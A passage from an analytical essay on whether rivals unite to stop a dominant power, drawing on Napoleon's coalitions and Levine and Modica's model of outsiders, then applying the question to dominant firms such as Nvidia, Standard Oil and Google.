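In a companion article to these case studies, the researchers argued that one clear counterexample refutes a universal law, and they had eight. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni disputed their conclusion in a 2009 comment, "The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?", and the researchers replied in "A Comedy of Errors?".

A defender of the theory can concede that it isn't a universal law and lose little of practical value. Smoking causes cancer even though some smokers live to ninety, and states might likewise resist a leader in most cases but not all. A defender can also say that the theory applies only where states know roughly how strong the others are, which Tlaxcala and perhaps Pergamon did not. But using this defence for every failure would excuse too much, because rivals are usually unsure about the leader. If balancing works only among well-informed states, a leader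 can prevent it by keeping secrets.

Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the question in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* and concluded that at most a weak version of balance-of-power theory could survive. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, he explained that this version keeps Waltz's pressures on states but separates them from his prediction about the result. States feel pressure to resist a rising leader, but we can't infer that they will stop it. This seems right, and it makes the theory little help in judging whether a leader can win.

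Cases with exactly three powers also show that resisting the strongest does not always stop it. Motin (2024) studied the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC and China in the third and sixth centuries AD. He found that the two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest, as Bob and Cal did against Ann in the three-person duel, and that when one of the three suddenly declined, the other two raced to prey on it.

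But in China, alliances only delayed conquest. In the third century, the southern kingdoms of Shu and Wu allied against the larger Wei, fought each other, and then reconciled. Wei conquered Shu in 263, and the dynasty that replaced Wei's conquered Wu in 280. In the 570s, the northern kingdom of Qi, which had kept Zhou in the west busy, grew weak. Chen, in the south, helped to bring Qi down by seizing some of its territory, and Zhou took the rest. Zhou's successors conquered Chen in 589.

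### Europe by land and by sea

Europe is the best case for the theory. Since 1500 nobody has ruled the continent for long, although several rulers came close enough to alarm the other states. But the historian Paul Schroeder argued in 1994 that European states under threat often hid or joined the stronger side. A letter in *Correspondence* (1995) accuses him of conceptual mistakes but accepts his evidence that states in the aggregate do not balance, and calls the finding important.

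Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, reconciled much of this evidence by examining alliances over the past five centuries and separating how the great powers treated the leading power on the European continent from how they treated the leading power at sea. They found that the great powers often formed coalitions against the leading land power. Their 2005 study had found that this tendency was clearest when one state had about a third or more of the great powers' military strength on land.

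At sea, the pattern was the reverse. Coalitions against the leading naval power were much rarer, and they became fewer and smaller as its naval strength grew. States formed more and larger alliances with the leading sea power than against it. Levy and Thompson therefore do not find it puzzling that no grand coalition formed against the United States after the Cold War.

They attribute the difference to what the leaders wanted. A land power that expands takes its neighbours' territory, while a sea power mostly wants access to their markets. In 1810, a merchant in Lisbon had much more to fear from a French army than from a British fleet. There were exceptions, such as the war of 1778 to 1783, in which France, Spain and the Netherlands fought Britain while it was trying to keep its American colonies.

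Another possible explanation is that sea powers alarm others less because they are less able to conquer them. A navy can blockade a capital but can't occupy it. The two explanations are hard to separate using European history, because the leading sea powers had both modest aims on the continent and small armies. The difference matters for judging a leader that lives by trade but could later turn its strength to conquest. Rivals will see that change coming if they look at the leader's ability, but may miss it if they look at its aims.

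The British conquest of India suggests that rivals can fail to recognize which power is becoming the strongest. The East India Company arrived to trade and had become a territorial power by the 1760s. In 1790 two of the strongest Indian states, Hyderabad and the Maratha confederacy, joined the Company in a war against a third, Mysore. The Company and Hyderabad finally defeated Mysore in 1799. By 1818 the Company had defeated the Marathas too, and Hyderabad survived as its dependant. All three states had large armies, but they never fought the Company together at full strength.

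### Neighbours that a conqueror cannot reach

If balancing is this unreliable, we need another explanation for why Europe stayed divided while China was so often united. In *Survival of the Weakest*, Levine and Modica (2022) look for one in the influence of outsiders, which they define as societies that can interfere with the main contestants but are hard for them to attack in return.

England is their chief example. The Channel did not protect Britain from Julius Caesar, but after about 1400 better ships and a standing navy let England guard its short coast and land troops almost anywhere on the long coast opposite. England could therefore join the centuries of conflict between France and the German and Austrian lands when it chose, and withdraw when it had to.

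Outsiders can weaken a hegemon by sheltering rebels or sending them weapons. They can also send an army, as France did in the American War of Independence. Levine and Modica note that at the last major battle 11,000 American soldiers fought beside 8,000 French ones and depended on a French fleet. Or outsiders can wait until the hegemon's army is busy far away and then attack somewhere else. They have good reason to do these things, because a single power that controls the whole region opposite them would be far more dangerous than two that are fighting each other.

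To see how much this can matter, suppose that in any year a balance between two states has a chance *a* of ending in conquest, and a hegemony has a chance *b* of breaking up through revolt. Over a long period, the share of time under hegemony will be:

share = a / (a + b)

If a conqueror's chance of establishing hegemony equals the rebels' chance of ending it, hegemony exists half the time. An outsider that halves the conqueror's chance and doubles the rebels' reduces that share to a fifth. Conquest is still possible, but the resulting hegemony is short-lived.

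In Levine and Modica's own, more detailed model, two societies each hold one unit of land, and one may conquer the other. Each society has merchants and soldiers. The soldiers take a large share of the merchants' wealth in an "extractive" society and a small share in an "inclusive" one. The ruling group, soldiers or merchants, decides whether to start a war and how hard to fight. Outsiders make a revolt against a hegemon more likely to succeed and an attack on an independent neighbour less likely to. Because all-out wars are rare, the system spends nearly all its time in one arrangement over the long run.

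They prove that the arrangement depends on the outsiders' strength and on how well walls protect a defender:

| | Fortifications work well | Fortifications work badly |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders are weak | one extractive empire | one extractive empire |
| Outsiders are strong | several extractive states | several inclusive states |

The bottom right-hand result holds only if the inclusive states leave their merchants with enough wealth. It is surprising because the extractive state is more likely to win a direct contest. But merchants gain nothing from occupying a neighbour, since soldiers collect the proceeds. An empire run by merchants therefore puts up little resistance when the conquered rebel, and it soon breaks apart again. Unless the occupiers have strong walls, holding on takes more effort than they are willing to make.

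Levine and Modica apply this to Europe, India and China. Europe had strong outsiders, and cannon made its old walls much less useful, so it came to have several competing and relatively inclusive states. India also had strong outsiders, in Central Asia, but modern siege weapons arrived late. It usually had several states, and they were extractive. They argue that the decisive event in China was the rise of Genghis Khan, whose empire weakened the outsiders there and allowed one large state after another to form.

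The Chinese case is the weakest of the three. The Han and Tang dynasties had united the country for centuries before Genghis Khan was born, so the theory holds only if outsiders were weak then too. In 1644 the Manchus invaded and took over the whole empire instead of breaking it up. An outsider strong enough to disrupt a hegemon may also be strong enough to replace it, as Rome did in Greece, but the outsiders in the model never make decisions.

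Still, a rival that the leader can't reach can survive several defeats, so it may do more to help the others resist than a bigger rival next door would. Adding up the rivals' resources would miss this. Kaufman and colleagues mention a similar argument by the historian Ludwig Dehio, who thought Europe stayed balanced because new powers on its edges, above all Russia and the United States, kept entering the contest.

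### Seven coalitions against France

Between 1792 and 1815, France fought seven coalitions. Its four serious rivals were Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia. Napoleon was one general among several in the first war, seized power during the second and ruled throughout the rest. France beat or outlasted the first five coalitions.

| War | Rivals that fought France | Rivals that did not |
|---|---|---|
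| 1792–97 | Austria, Britain, Prussia (until 1795) | Russia |
| 1798–1802 | Austria, Britain, Russia (until 1799) | Prussia |
| 1805 | Austria, Britain, Russia | Prussia |
| 1806–07 | Britain, Prussia, Russia | Austria |
| 1809 | Austria, Britain | Prussia, Russia |
| 1813–14 | all four (Austria from August 1813) | none |
| 1815 | all four | none |

France never lost to a coalition from which one of the four was missing, and it lost both times when all four took part.

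Even the rivals that did fight rarely fought together. In 1805 an Austrian army advanced into southern Germany without waiting for the Russians. Napoleon surrounded it at Ulm in October and took most of it prisoner, then beat the Russians and the remaining Austrians at Austerlitz in December. In 1806 Prussia, which had stayed out of the 1805 war, fought almost alone. Napoleon destroyed its main armies on a single day in October, before the Russians could reach them, and defeated the Russians in 1807. When Austria went to war with France again in 1809, Russia was formally on the French side.

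Napoleon also used offers of territory to keep his rivals divided. Late in 1805 Prussia was about to join Austria and Russia against him, and it sent an envoy with a near-ultimatum. After Napoleon's victory at Austerlitz, the envoy instead signed a treaty that gave Prussia Hanover, a German state that belonged to the British king. By the spring, Britain and Prussia were at war. Schweller's phrase "bandwagoning for profit" describes Prussia's choice well, although Prussia kept Hanover for less than a year.

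In 1812, at the height of his power, Napoleon invaded Russia with around 600,000 men, including contingents from Austria and Prussia. This fits poorly with the theory that states unite against the strongest, since his former enemies were marching with him when they should have feared him most. Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo argued in 1996 that the Napoleonic period counts against the theory for similar reasons. The great coalition formed only in 1813, after he had lost most of that army. Prussia changed sides in the winter and Austria in August. Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria therefore united against a leader who was already badly weakened, so their unity doesn't fully explain their victory.

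Napoleon was still dangerous. He raised a new army within months and beat the Russians and Prussians twice in May 1813. During a summer truce, the allies met at the castle of Trachenberg in Silesia and worked out how to fight him. One of them, the Swedish crown prince Bernadotte, knew the French army well because he had been one of its marshals.

The Trachenberg Plan, as the Austrians revised it, divided the allied forces into three large armies around Napoleon's position in Saxony. If he led his troops against one of them in person, that army was to retreat while the other two advanced against his flanks and supply lines and fought the forces under his marshals. When he turned to help a marshal, the armies would swap roles. They would accept a battle with him only when all three were close enough to support one another.

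The Duke of Wellington thought that Napoleon's presence on a battlefield was worth 40,000 men. Suppose he was right and each side has three armies of 100,000. If the allies fight wherever Napoleon appears, they face the equivalent of 140,000 men. If they retreat from him and fight his other armies, they face only 100,000 each time. A coalition with several armies can do this because even an outstanding leader can only be in one place at a time.

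The allies' strategy of avoiding Napoleon and attacking his subordinates worked, with one serious lapse. Between 23 August and 6 September 1813, they defeated four separate forces under his subordinates. During the same two weeks, the largest allied army attacked Dresden, failed to withdraw when Napoleon arrived, and lost more than 30,000 men. Meanwhile, he exhausted his young soldiers by marching them back and forth after opponents who avoided battle. In October the three allied armies closed in on him at Leipzig, where about 200,000 men under his command faced more than 300,000. He lost, and most of his German allies changed sides.

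Napoleon's rivals had also learned from him. Prussia had rebuilt its army after the disaster of 1806, and by 1813 both Austria and Russia organised their troops in corps, as the French did. These were large units that could march separately and fight on their own for a time. This is internal balancing as Waltz described it, and it took about seven years and several lost wars.

### British money and distance

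Britain contributed fewer soldiers to these wars than its partners, but it was the only one of the four that never had to submit. Its navy had defeated the French and Spanish fleets at Trafalgar in October 1805, so Napoleon could not cross the Channel. He tried to ruin Britain by closing Europe to its trade. He sent armies into Portugal and Spain to enforce the ban, and he invaded Russia partly because it refused to keep to it.

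Levine and Modica give the example of Wellington, who invaded French-dominated Spain as soon as Napoleon had committed his army to the march on Moscow. The British had been fighting in Portugal and Spain since 1808, so Wellington was continuing a war as well as seizing an opportunity. The example still fits their idea, because France could not send all its forces against Russia while a British army could land, retreat to its ships and return.

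Britain also paid its partners about £66 million in subsidies between 1793 and 1815, with the largest sums near the end. Money alone was not enough to win. In 1805 Britain offered £1.25 million a year for every 100,000 men an ally put in the field, and the coalition still collapsed within months. But subsidies could reduce free-riding, because Britain had the most money and its allies had the most men. In June 1813 Britain promised Russia and Prussia £2 million in exchange for armies of 160,000 and 80,000 men respectively and an agreement not to make peace separately.

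The coalition still nearly broke up. In February 1814, with the allies inside France, Napoleon defeated part of the Prussian and Russian forces in several quick battles, and the Austrians, who did not want Russia to become too strong, were inclined to negotiate. The four powers responded in March with the Treaty of Chaumont. Each agreed to keep 150,000 men in the war and to make no separate peace, Britain promised a further £5 million for the year, and the alliance was to last for twenty years. Paris fell at the end of the month. In the terms of the coalition experiments, the allies had made promises to one another that they would be worse off breaking, and Napoleon had nothing comparable to offer.

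When Napoleon escaped from exile and returned to Paris in March 1815, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia renewed their alliance within a week. In June he attacked Wellington's British-led army and the Prussians in Belgium before the Austrians and Russians could arrive. He tried to beat the two armies separately, an approach that had worked ten years before. He beat the Prussians on 16 June, but they retreated in a direction that kept them close to Wellington and came to his aid at Waterloo two days later. Had they stayed away, Napoleon might well have won that battle, but he would still have had to face several hundred thousand Austrians and Russians.

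### The best general still lost

Ethan Arsht published a statistical ranking of generals in 2017 that shows how little a general's brilliance can decide. He collected data on 3,580 battles and 6,619 generals from Wikipedia and adapted a method from baseball. His model estimated each side's chance of winning from troop numbers. He then gave generals credit for winning more often than an average commander would have with the same forces, and added up that credit over each general's career.

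Arsht ranked Napoleon first, with 16.7 wins above the average commander, and Julius Caesar second, with 7.4. Napoleon won 38 of the 43 battles that Arsht counted for him, including 17 against difficult odds, and was at a disadvantage in all five that he lost.

The ranking has weaknesses. Wikipedia covers some wars far better than others, its troop numbers for ancient battles are doubtful, and a career total favours generals who fought often. Alexander the Great won all nine of his listed battles but ranks well below Napoleon. The method also credits the commander with everything that troop numbers don't explain, such as better-trained soldiers, and the French army of 1805 was very well trained.

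Even if we accept the ranking, it only measures success in battles. Napoleon won 38 out of 43, or 88 percent, and a general who wins at that rate has only a one in three chance of winning nine battles in a row. His enemies could lose a battle, give up a province and come back a few years later, as Austria did four times, but he could not recover from a defeat like Leipzig.

The case therefore supports both sides of the larger argument. A leading state with perhaps the best commander in history, and one of the best armies, dominated most of Europe for years because its rivals fought it only one or two at a time. It lost when they united, stayed united and refused to fight on its terms. They had to do this twice, and learning to do it the first time took them more than twenty years and six attempts.

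### How much can the record prove?

We have only a few independent cases. Historians commonly list five bids for mastery of modern Europe, by the Habsburgs in the sixteenth century, Louis XIV, Napoleon, and Germany twice. All five failed. If the true chance of stopping such a bid were only 55 percent, all five would still fail about one time in twenty, so we can't rule out a chance that low. England or Britain also opposed all five, so the cases aren't fully independent. They may be better evidence of the value of having Britain on an island than of how well coalitions work in general.

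Whether balancing usually worked also depends on what we count. Kaufman and colleagues measure how common hegemony was by counting decades. In ancient China, seven states coexisted for about 25 decades before Qin conquered the others, and a single empire then lasted, with a short break, for about 40 decades. By that measure, balance prevailed less than two fifths of the time. But if we count attempts at domination, balancing worked more often than it failed, because the other states stopped two leaders, Wei and Qi, before failing against Qin.

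Both counts are correct, and together they show that rivals have to stop every leader, while a leader that can hold what it conquers has to succeed only once. If a serious bid comes once a century and rivals have an 80 percent chance of stopping each one, their chance of stopping all five bids in five centuries is only 33 percent.

The answer also depends on how strength is measured. In 1810 France had the strongest army in Europe, and Britain had the strongest navy and the best credit. Austria's war against France in 1809 counts as balancing if France was the leader, but if money and ships matter more, Austria arguably joined the strongest side. Levy and Thompson deal with this by treating land and sea as separate systems, which is reasonable, but a different division could give a different answer.

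The hardest problem is that a record of wars includes only the leaders who tried to dominate others. A ruler who expects a coalition to form in response may never try, so the threat of balancing can work without leaving a battle or an alliance to count. American restraint during the nuclear monopoly after 1945 might be an example, although it had several other possible causes. Otto von Bismarck is a better-documented case. After uniting Germany by war in 1871, he spent nearly two decades avoiding further conquests in Europe. In a note of 1877, he admitted to a "nightmare of coalitions" and thought that German ministers would have it for a long time, perhaps for ever.

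## When does a leading firm take a whole market?

Bismarck feared coalitions because no authority above the states of Europe would have protected Germany from one. A leading firm competes under a government that can tax it, fine it or break it up, so it never has the kind of control a conqueror has. In a market, control means the power to set prices and terms and to keep new competitors out. In 1956, the United States Supreme Court similarly defined monopoly power as "the power to control prices or exclude competition".

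A firm can have a large share of sales without much of this power. Suppose the leader raises its price by 1 percent. Buyers cut their total purchases by e percent, and the rivals, who can now charge more too, expand their sales by f percent. If the leader's share of sales is s, its most profitable price gives it a margin of:

margin = s / (e + (1 − s) × f)

The margin is the fraction of the price that remains after subtracting the cost of making one more unit. When e is 1, a leader with 90 percent of the market, facing rivals who can expand quickly (f = 10), has a margin of 45 percent. A leader with only 60 percent, facing rivals who can hardly expand (f = 1), has a margin of 43 percent. The first leader looks like a monopoly but has only slightly more power over prices than the second.

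### How a small lead becomes a large share

Large firms have an advantage when most of the cost comes before the first sale. Writing a computer program might cost $100 million, while each extra copy costs almost nothing. A firm with 8 million customers has to collect $12.50 from each to recover its costs, and a rival with 2 million has to collect $50.

Firms also become more efficient as they produce more. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 percent with each doubling of the number already built. Suppose a firm's unit cost falls by 20 percent each time its total output to date doubles. A firm that has made four times as much as its rival is two doublings ahead, so its unit cost is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent of the rival's. It could set its price at the rival's unit cost and keep 36 percent of that price as profit.

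That advantage shrinks if the leader stops outselling the rival. If the leader has made 400 units and the rival 100, and each then makes 100 a year, the leader's cost will be 93 percent of the rival's after ten years.

Firms also learn from their rivals' production. In a 1994 study of seven generations of memory chips, Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found the same 20 percent learning rate, but a firm learned about a third as much from a chip made by a competitor as from one of its own. Suppose our leader has 3 units of cumulative output and nine rivals have 1 unit each. The leader's cost is 70 percent of a rival's if firms learn only from their own output, but 92 percent if they also learn from each other at the rate Irwin and Klenow found.

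A product has a network effect when it becomes more useful as more people use it. Suppose people value a messaging service at its quality plus one point for every 10 percent of customers who use it. If the leader has 60 percent of customers and its only rival has 40 percent, the rival's quality has to be two points higher to attract the next customer. If the leader has 90 percent and the rival has 10 percent, the gap has to be eight points. Each customer who joins the leader makes the next one harder for the rival to win, so the leader can end up with the whole market.

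Buyers sometimes prefer the best product even if it is only slightly better. The economist Sherwin Rosen's "The Economics of Superstars" (1981) explains how this can produce very large differences in income. A recording lets one singer serve millions of listeners at little extra cost, and hearing several mediocre singers is no substitute for hearing an excellent one.

We can express Rosen's idea with the contest formula by letting γ measure how strongly buyers respond to quality. Suppose one product is 5 percent better than each of nine others. If γ is 1, the better product gets 10 percent of sales, hardly more than an equal share. If γ is 20, it gets 23 percent, and if γ is 100, it gets 94 percent.

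In *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, Perri (2012) disputes part of this account. He argues that a few firms can take a large share of earnings even in markets without the features Rosen described, and that small differences in quality need not lead to large differences in earnings. We therefore can't tell from a firm's huge share whether its product is slightly better or much better, or whether the firm was just lucky.

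Luck can matter a great deal. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the titles. Others were split into eight groups and could see how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. Seeing the counts made the hits bigger, but the hits differed between groups, and one song came first in one group and fortieth in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but most of the others could finish almost anywhere in the rankings.

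### What stops a leader from taking everything

People's tastes differ for many products. No single restaurant serves a whole city, because diners like different food and don't want the same meal every night. Varied tastes mean a low γ in the formula, so even a much better product leaves room for others.

Customers may also use several suppliers at once. Many drivers work for both Uber and Lyft, and plenty of people have three messaging apps. A smaller firm then has to win only some of a customer's business, and the customer can try it without leaving the leader. Leaders often respond by using exclusive contracts or making it harder to switch.

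A new generation of technology can wipe out a firm's lead. Irwin and Klenow found that experience making one generation of memory chips did little to help firms make the next. In 2007, when the first iPhone came out, Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones. Six years later, it agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft.

The leader may also hesitate to replace a product that still makes money. Suppose it earns $100 million a year from its current product, and a new one would earn $120 million a year but make the old one worthless. The leader would gain only $20 million a year by launching it, while an outsider who took over the market would gain the full $120 million. Kenneth Arrow pointed out this difference in 1962.

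But the leader has more reason to launch the new product if it expects an outsider to do so anyway. Say competition would leave the leader with $40 million and give the outsider $60 million. By launching first, the leader keeps $80 million that it would otherwise lose, so it has more reason to launch than the outsider does. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for AI chips, seems to have reasoned this way. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, Nvidia's new B300 chip brought in most of its AI revenue in January 2026, while its once-dominant H100 brought in less than a tenth.

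### How long do leaders last?

Economists have disagreed for decades about how entrenched leading firms are, partly because they had no standard for what counts as a long time to lead a market. If a typical leader stays on top for twenty years, one economist may call that entrenched power and another healthy turnover.

In *Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate*, Sutton (2007) proposed pure chance as the standard for judging how long market leaders stay ahead. Chance produces longer leads than most people expect. If two people toss a fair coin 20 times, and one scores a point for heads and the other for tails, there is a 35 percent chance that one of them is never behind and only a 6 percent chance that each leads for half of the game.

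Sutton followed 45 narrowly defined Japanese industries, from beer to elevators, for about 23 years from the mid-1970s. He chose Japan because its leading firms rarely merged, so a change of leader usually meant that one firm had outsold another. A firm with a large share tended to gain or lose more percentage points in a year than a small one, but less in proportion to its size. He used this regularity to simulate what would happen if the gap between the top two firms moved at random, with no tendency to widen or close. Sutton (2004), a working-paper version, gives the results:

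| Years later | Industries where the second firm had overtaken the leader | Predicted by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.1 |
| 15 | 11 | 14.7 |

After 15 years, the second firm had overtaken the leader in about a quarter of the industries, compared with a third expected by chance alone. The difference could be luck, since the simulations produced anywhere from about 9 to 19 changes of leader. But there were also fewer changes than predicted from other starting dates, and in two of those cases luck is an unlikely explanation.

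Another test used data from 18 industries to track two leading firms after they had drawn level. If neither firm had a lasting advantage, one should have overtaken the other again in the second half of the remaining years in 9 of these industries, but this happened in only 5. So leaders last somewhat longer than expected by chance, but not much longer. No newcomer overtook a leader in any of the 45 industries.

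These industries show how hard it is to predict which leaders will last. Cash registers went from mechanical to electronic to networked machines, and market shares changed sharply. Margarine makers constantly launched new varieties, but rivals copied every success and shares hardly moved. Japanese brewers fought a "packaging war" with oddly shaped containers in the late 1970s, to no effect. Then Asahi, the fourth-largest brewer, launched a dry beer, and it rose to second place because its rivals were slow to respond. Sutton doubts that an outsider could have known in advance which of the brewers' ideas would matter.

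His data make leaders look safer than they were, because they can miss rivals from outside an industry. The industries include typewriters and colour film. A firm could lead either market until the end and still lose its business to word processors or digital cameras, whose makers would not appear in the figures.

### Have large firms taken over the economy?

*100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) compiles a century of American tax statistics on companies of different sizes. Since the early 1930s, the largest 1 percent of corporations have increased their share of all corporate assets from 70 to 97 percent, and the largest 0.1 percent have increased theirs from 47 to 88 percent. Most of the increase came before the 1970s in manufacturing and mining, and afterwards in services and retail. A 2021 draft by Kwon and colleagues found that the increase in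 concentration in an industry closely followed its investment in research and information technology.

These figures cover a large group of firms. The United States has millions of corporations, so the top 0.1 percent includes several thousand. Studies of only the 20 or so biggest companies tend to find weaker trends, as Kwon and colleagues note. Profits have not risen as a share of sales over the long term, though we might expect them to if large firms had steadily gained power over prices.

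Concentration can rise nationally while it falls in every local market. For example, ten towns of equal size might each have a single, separately owned shop. If a chain opens a branch in every town and takes half of the sales, the largest firm's national share rises from 10 percent to 50, but shoppers in each town have two shops to choose from instead of one. Kwon and colleagues cite research suggesting that something like this may have happened in some American markets, but they make no claim about market power.

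So large firms have pulled away from small ones over the past century, without any single firm pulling away from the other large ones.

### How followers combine

The smaller firms in a market can cancel a leader's network effect by making their products compatible. In the messaging example, suppose the leader has a quarter of the customers and nine rivals split the rest equally. The leader's network is worth 2.5 points to each user, and each rival's is worth 0.8. If the nine rivals let their customers message one another, their joint network is worth 7.5 points, five more than the leader's.

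Nine computer makers did something very similar in 1988. IBM had set the standard for personal computers but had lost control of it to companies that copied its machines. In 1987 it introduced a new design for connecting add-on cards and asked for royalties from anyone who used it. Compaq and eight others, including Hewlett-Packard, NEC and Olivetti, responded with a shared design that still worked with customers' old cards. IBM's design did not become the standard, and IBM never regained control of the market. The nine firms' design was never a great success either.

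This sort of coalition is easier to hold together than a wartime alliance, because a firm benefits from a shared standard only by using it. Members can also keep competing on everything else. Competition law limits their cooperation, though. Rivals may usually agree on a technical standard, such as the shape of a plug, but not on what they charge.

Small firms can also buy together. Independent American grocers formed the Independent Grocers Alliance in 1926 to get the sort of discounts that suppliers gave big chains such as A&P.

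Large customers sometimes create a competitor for their own supplier. When IBM chose Intel's processor for its first personal computer, it insisted that a second company be able to make the chip. AMD became that second source, later grew into Intel's main rival, and now competes with Nvidia.

As in politics, the organiser of a coalition may become the next leader. In 2007 Google and 33 other companies formed an alliance around Android, a free operating system for phones. Android gave phone makers a way to compete with Apple, and most of the world's smartphones now use it. But Google set the conditions for using its most popular apps, and in 2018 the European Commission fined it €4.34 billion for imposing illegal restrictions on the manufacturers that had joined the alliance. Similarly, much of the power that IBM lost went to its rivals' suppliers, Intel and Microsoft.

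### Nvidia and its customers

Nvidia was once known mainly for video-game graphics (Koh, *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, 2026), but it now dominates the market for the high-end chips that train and run AI models. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026) puts its share of the market for AI accelerators at about 90 percent. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts its share of AI computing power at only about three-fifths. The figures probably differ because Google and Amazon make many chips for their own data centres, and these chips count as computing power but not as sales.

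According to Huxiu, a high-end Nvidia chip sells for around $30,000, and the company's profit margin is 75 percent, about 20 points above its nearest competitor's. At that margin, a $30,000 chip costs about $7,500 to supply. By the formula at the start of this section, a firm can keep such a margin only if its rivals can't expand quickly. Nvidia's rivals seem unable to, partly because Nvidia has reserved much of the advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips. Many programmers have also spent years writing software for Nvidia's CUDA system, which doesn't run on other companies' chips.

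The most serious challenge comes from Nvidia's own customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia's four or five largest customers provide about half of its data centre revenue. Buyers this large can afford to design their own chips. Google has around a quarter of the world's AI computing power, more than any other company, and already gets about three quarters of that from its own chips.

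Google and Amazon have begun selling their chips to others. OpenAI is developing a chip with Broadcom, and its competitor Anthropic has signed contracts worth tens of billions of dollars for chips from other suppliers. AMD's data centre revenue more than doubled in a year, to $6.7 billion a quarter. Huxiu, which reports all this, adds that about 150 companies are working on more than 200 designs for AI chips.

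If these rivals could produce enough chips, Nvidia's past sales would give it little protection. Epoch AI calculates that the world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold each year since 2022. At that rate, about 70 percent of it is less than a year old. A competitor that won every new order for a year would therefore end up supplying the chips for most of the world's AI computing power. So far this growth has helped Nvidia, because buyers in a hurry take whatever chips are available in large quantities.

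Nvidia's rivals have also tried a shared standard. AI data centres link many chips so tightly that they work almost as one, and Nvidia's technology for this, NVLink, gives customers a reason to buy everything from Nvidia. In May 2024 AMD, Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and others announced an open alternative called UALink, and Amazon joined later.

Nvidia responded in 2025 by letting other companies' chips connect to NVLink. In September it agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, which would make processors that work with NVLink. In December Amazon said that a future version of its own AI chip would support NVLink too. Neither company had to leave the UALink group, but both now had less need for it. Napoleon similarly gave Prussia less reason to fight him by offering it Hanover.

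So far, Nvidia's rivals have not weakened its dominance much. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, describes that dominance as spreading to inference, the running of finished AI models. Some had expected an opening for rivals there because inference suits a wider range of chips than training does. Hindustan Times expects Nvidia's rivals to gain ground slowly.

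This gives Nvidia a great deal of power over prices and terms, but not control over its rivals. Nvidia can't stop Google from making chips, and it depends on TSMC, which also manufactures for its competitors. It also has to obey governments, and US export controls ended its lead in China faster than any competitor has ended its lead in a large market. After the United States tightened the controls and official sales to China paused, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power there, by Epoch AI's estimate.

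### Standard Oil

The best-known example of a government overruling a leading firm is the case against Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller's company. By about 1880 the company refined around 90 percent of American oil. It was efficient, but it also got secret railway discounts that its rivals did not. In early 1872 Rockefeller bought 22 of his 26 competitors in Cleveland within a few weeks. They sold separately, so Rockefeller, like Qin, never had to face them all together. Many believed the railways were about to favour him so heavily that their businesses couldn't survive.

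Buying out rivals is the peaceful counterpart of conquest, but here the free-rider problem works against the leader. Each purchase reduces competition and raises the value of the remaining firms, so every owner wants to sell last. Some people even built new refineries hoping Standard Oil would pay to get rid of them.

The federal government sued Standard Oil in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ordered it to split into 34 companies. By then its share of refining had fallen to about 65 percent, because oil discoveries in Texas and elsewhere had let new companies such as Gulf and Texaco grow outside its control. Rockefeller received shares in all 34 companies and became richer as their value rose. For years, many of the companies avoided competing with one another. Two of the largest, which had become Exxon and Mobil, merged in 1999 with the government's permission.

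It is hard to say how much the court achieved. New oilfields had already ended Standard Oil's near-monopoly, but the ruling made it much riskier for anyone else to build a company the same way.

### Google

Google was a latecomer to search. In the late 1990s it competed with AltaVista, HotBot, Lycos and others. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) describes how it won by producing better results, which even its critics generally accept. The legal dispute is about how it kept its lead.

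In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google, which handled about 90 percent of American searches, had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In 2021 Google had paid $26.3 billion to Apple, phone companies and others, mostly to be the default search engine. These contracts took away much of its competitors' opportunity to win customers, because most people never change the default, even though switching takes seconds and costs nothing.

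In September 2025 Mehta refused the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, but he let it keep paying for default positions. In December he limited default contracts to one year. He was cautious partly because AI chatbots had started to compete with search engines, and he preferred to see how they would affect the market.

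Both sides appealed. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google's central argument, that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". The states that joined the case want the appeals court to ban payments for default positions altogether. Otherwise, as Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* puts it, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". According to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, the Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, more than six years after the government sued.

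Google also kept its whole advertising business. Another judge, Leonie Brinkema, found that it had illegally monopolised some of the technology for placing advertisements on websites, but she ordered it to change its conduct rather than sell anything. Vaheesan, whose institute filed briefs supporting the government in both cases, complains that the judges left Google with its "dangerous competitive weapons". Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three attempts by American agencies to break up large technology companies, all of them failures, with trials against Amazon and Apple still ahead.

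Vaheesan has a point about the payments, because a small search company can bid for a default position now that the contracts can't be exclusive, but it has to bid against a firm that can spend tens of billions of dollars a year. But Standard Oil's history gives some support to Mehta's approach, since new competitors had weakened that company before the court did. If chatbots don't weaken Google in the same way, or if Google comes to lead in chatbots too, the remedy will look much too mild.

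### From markets to war

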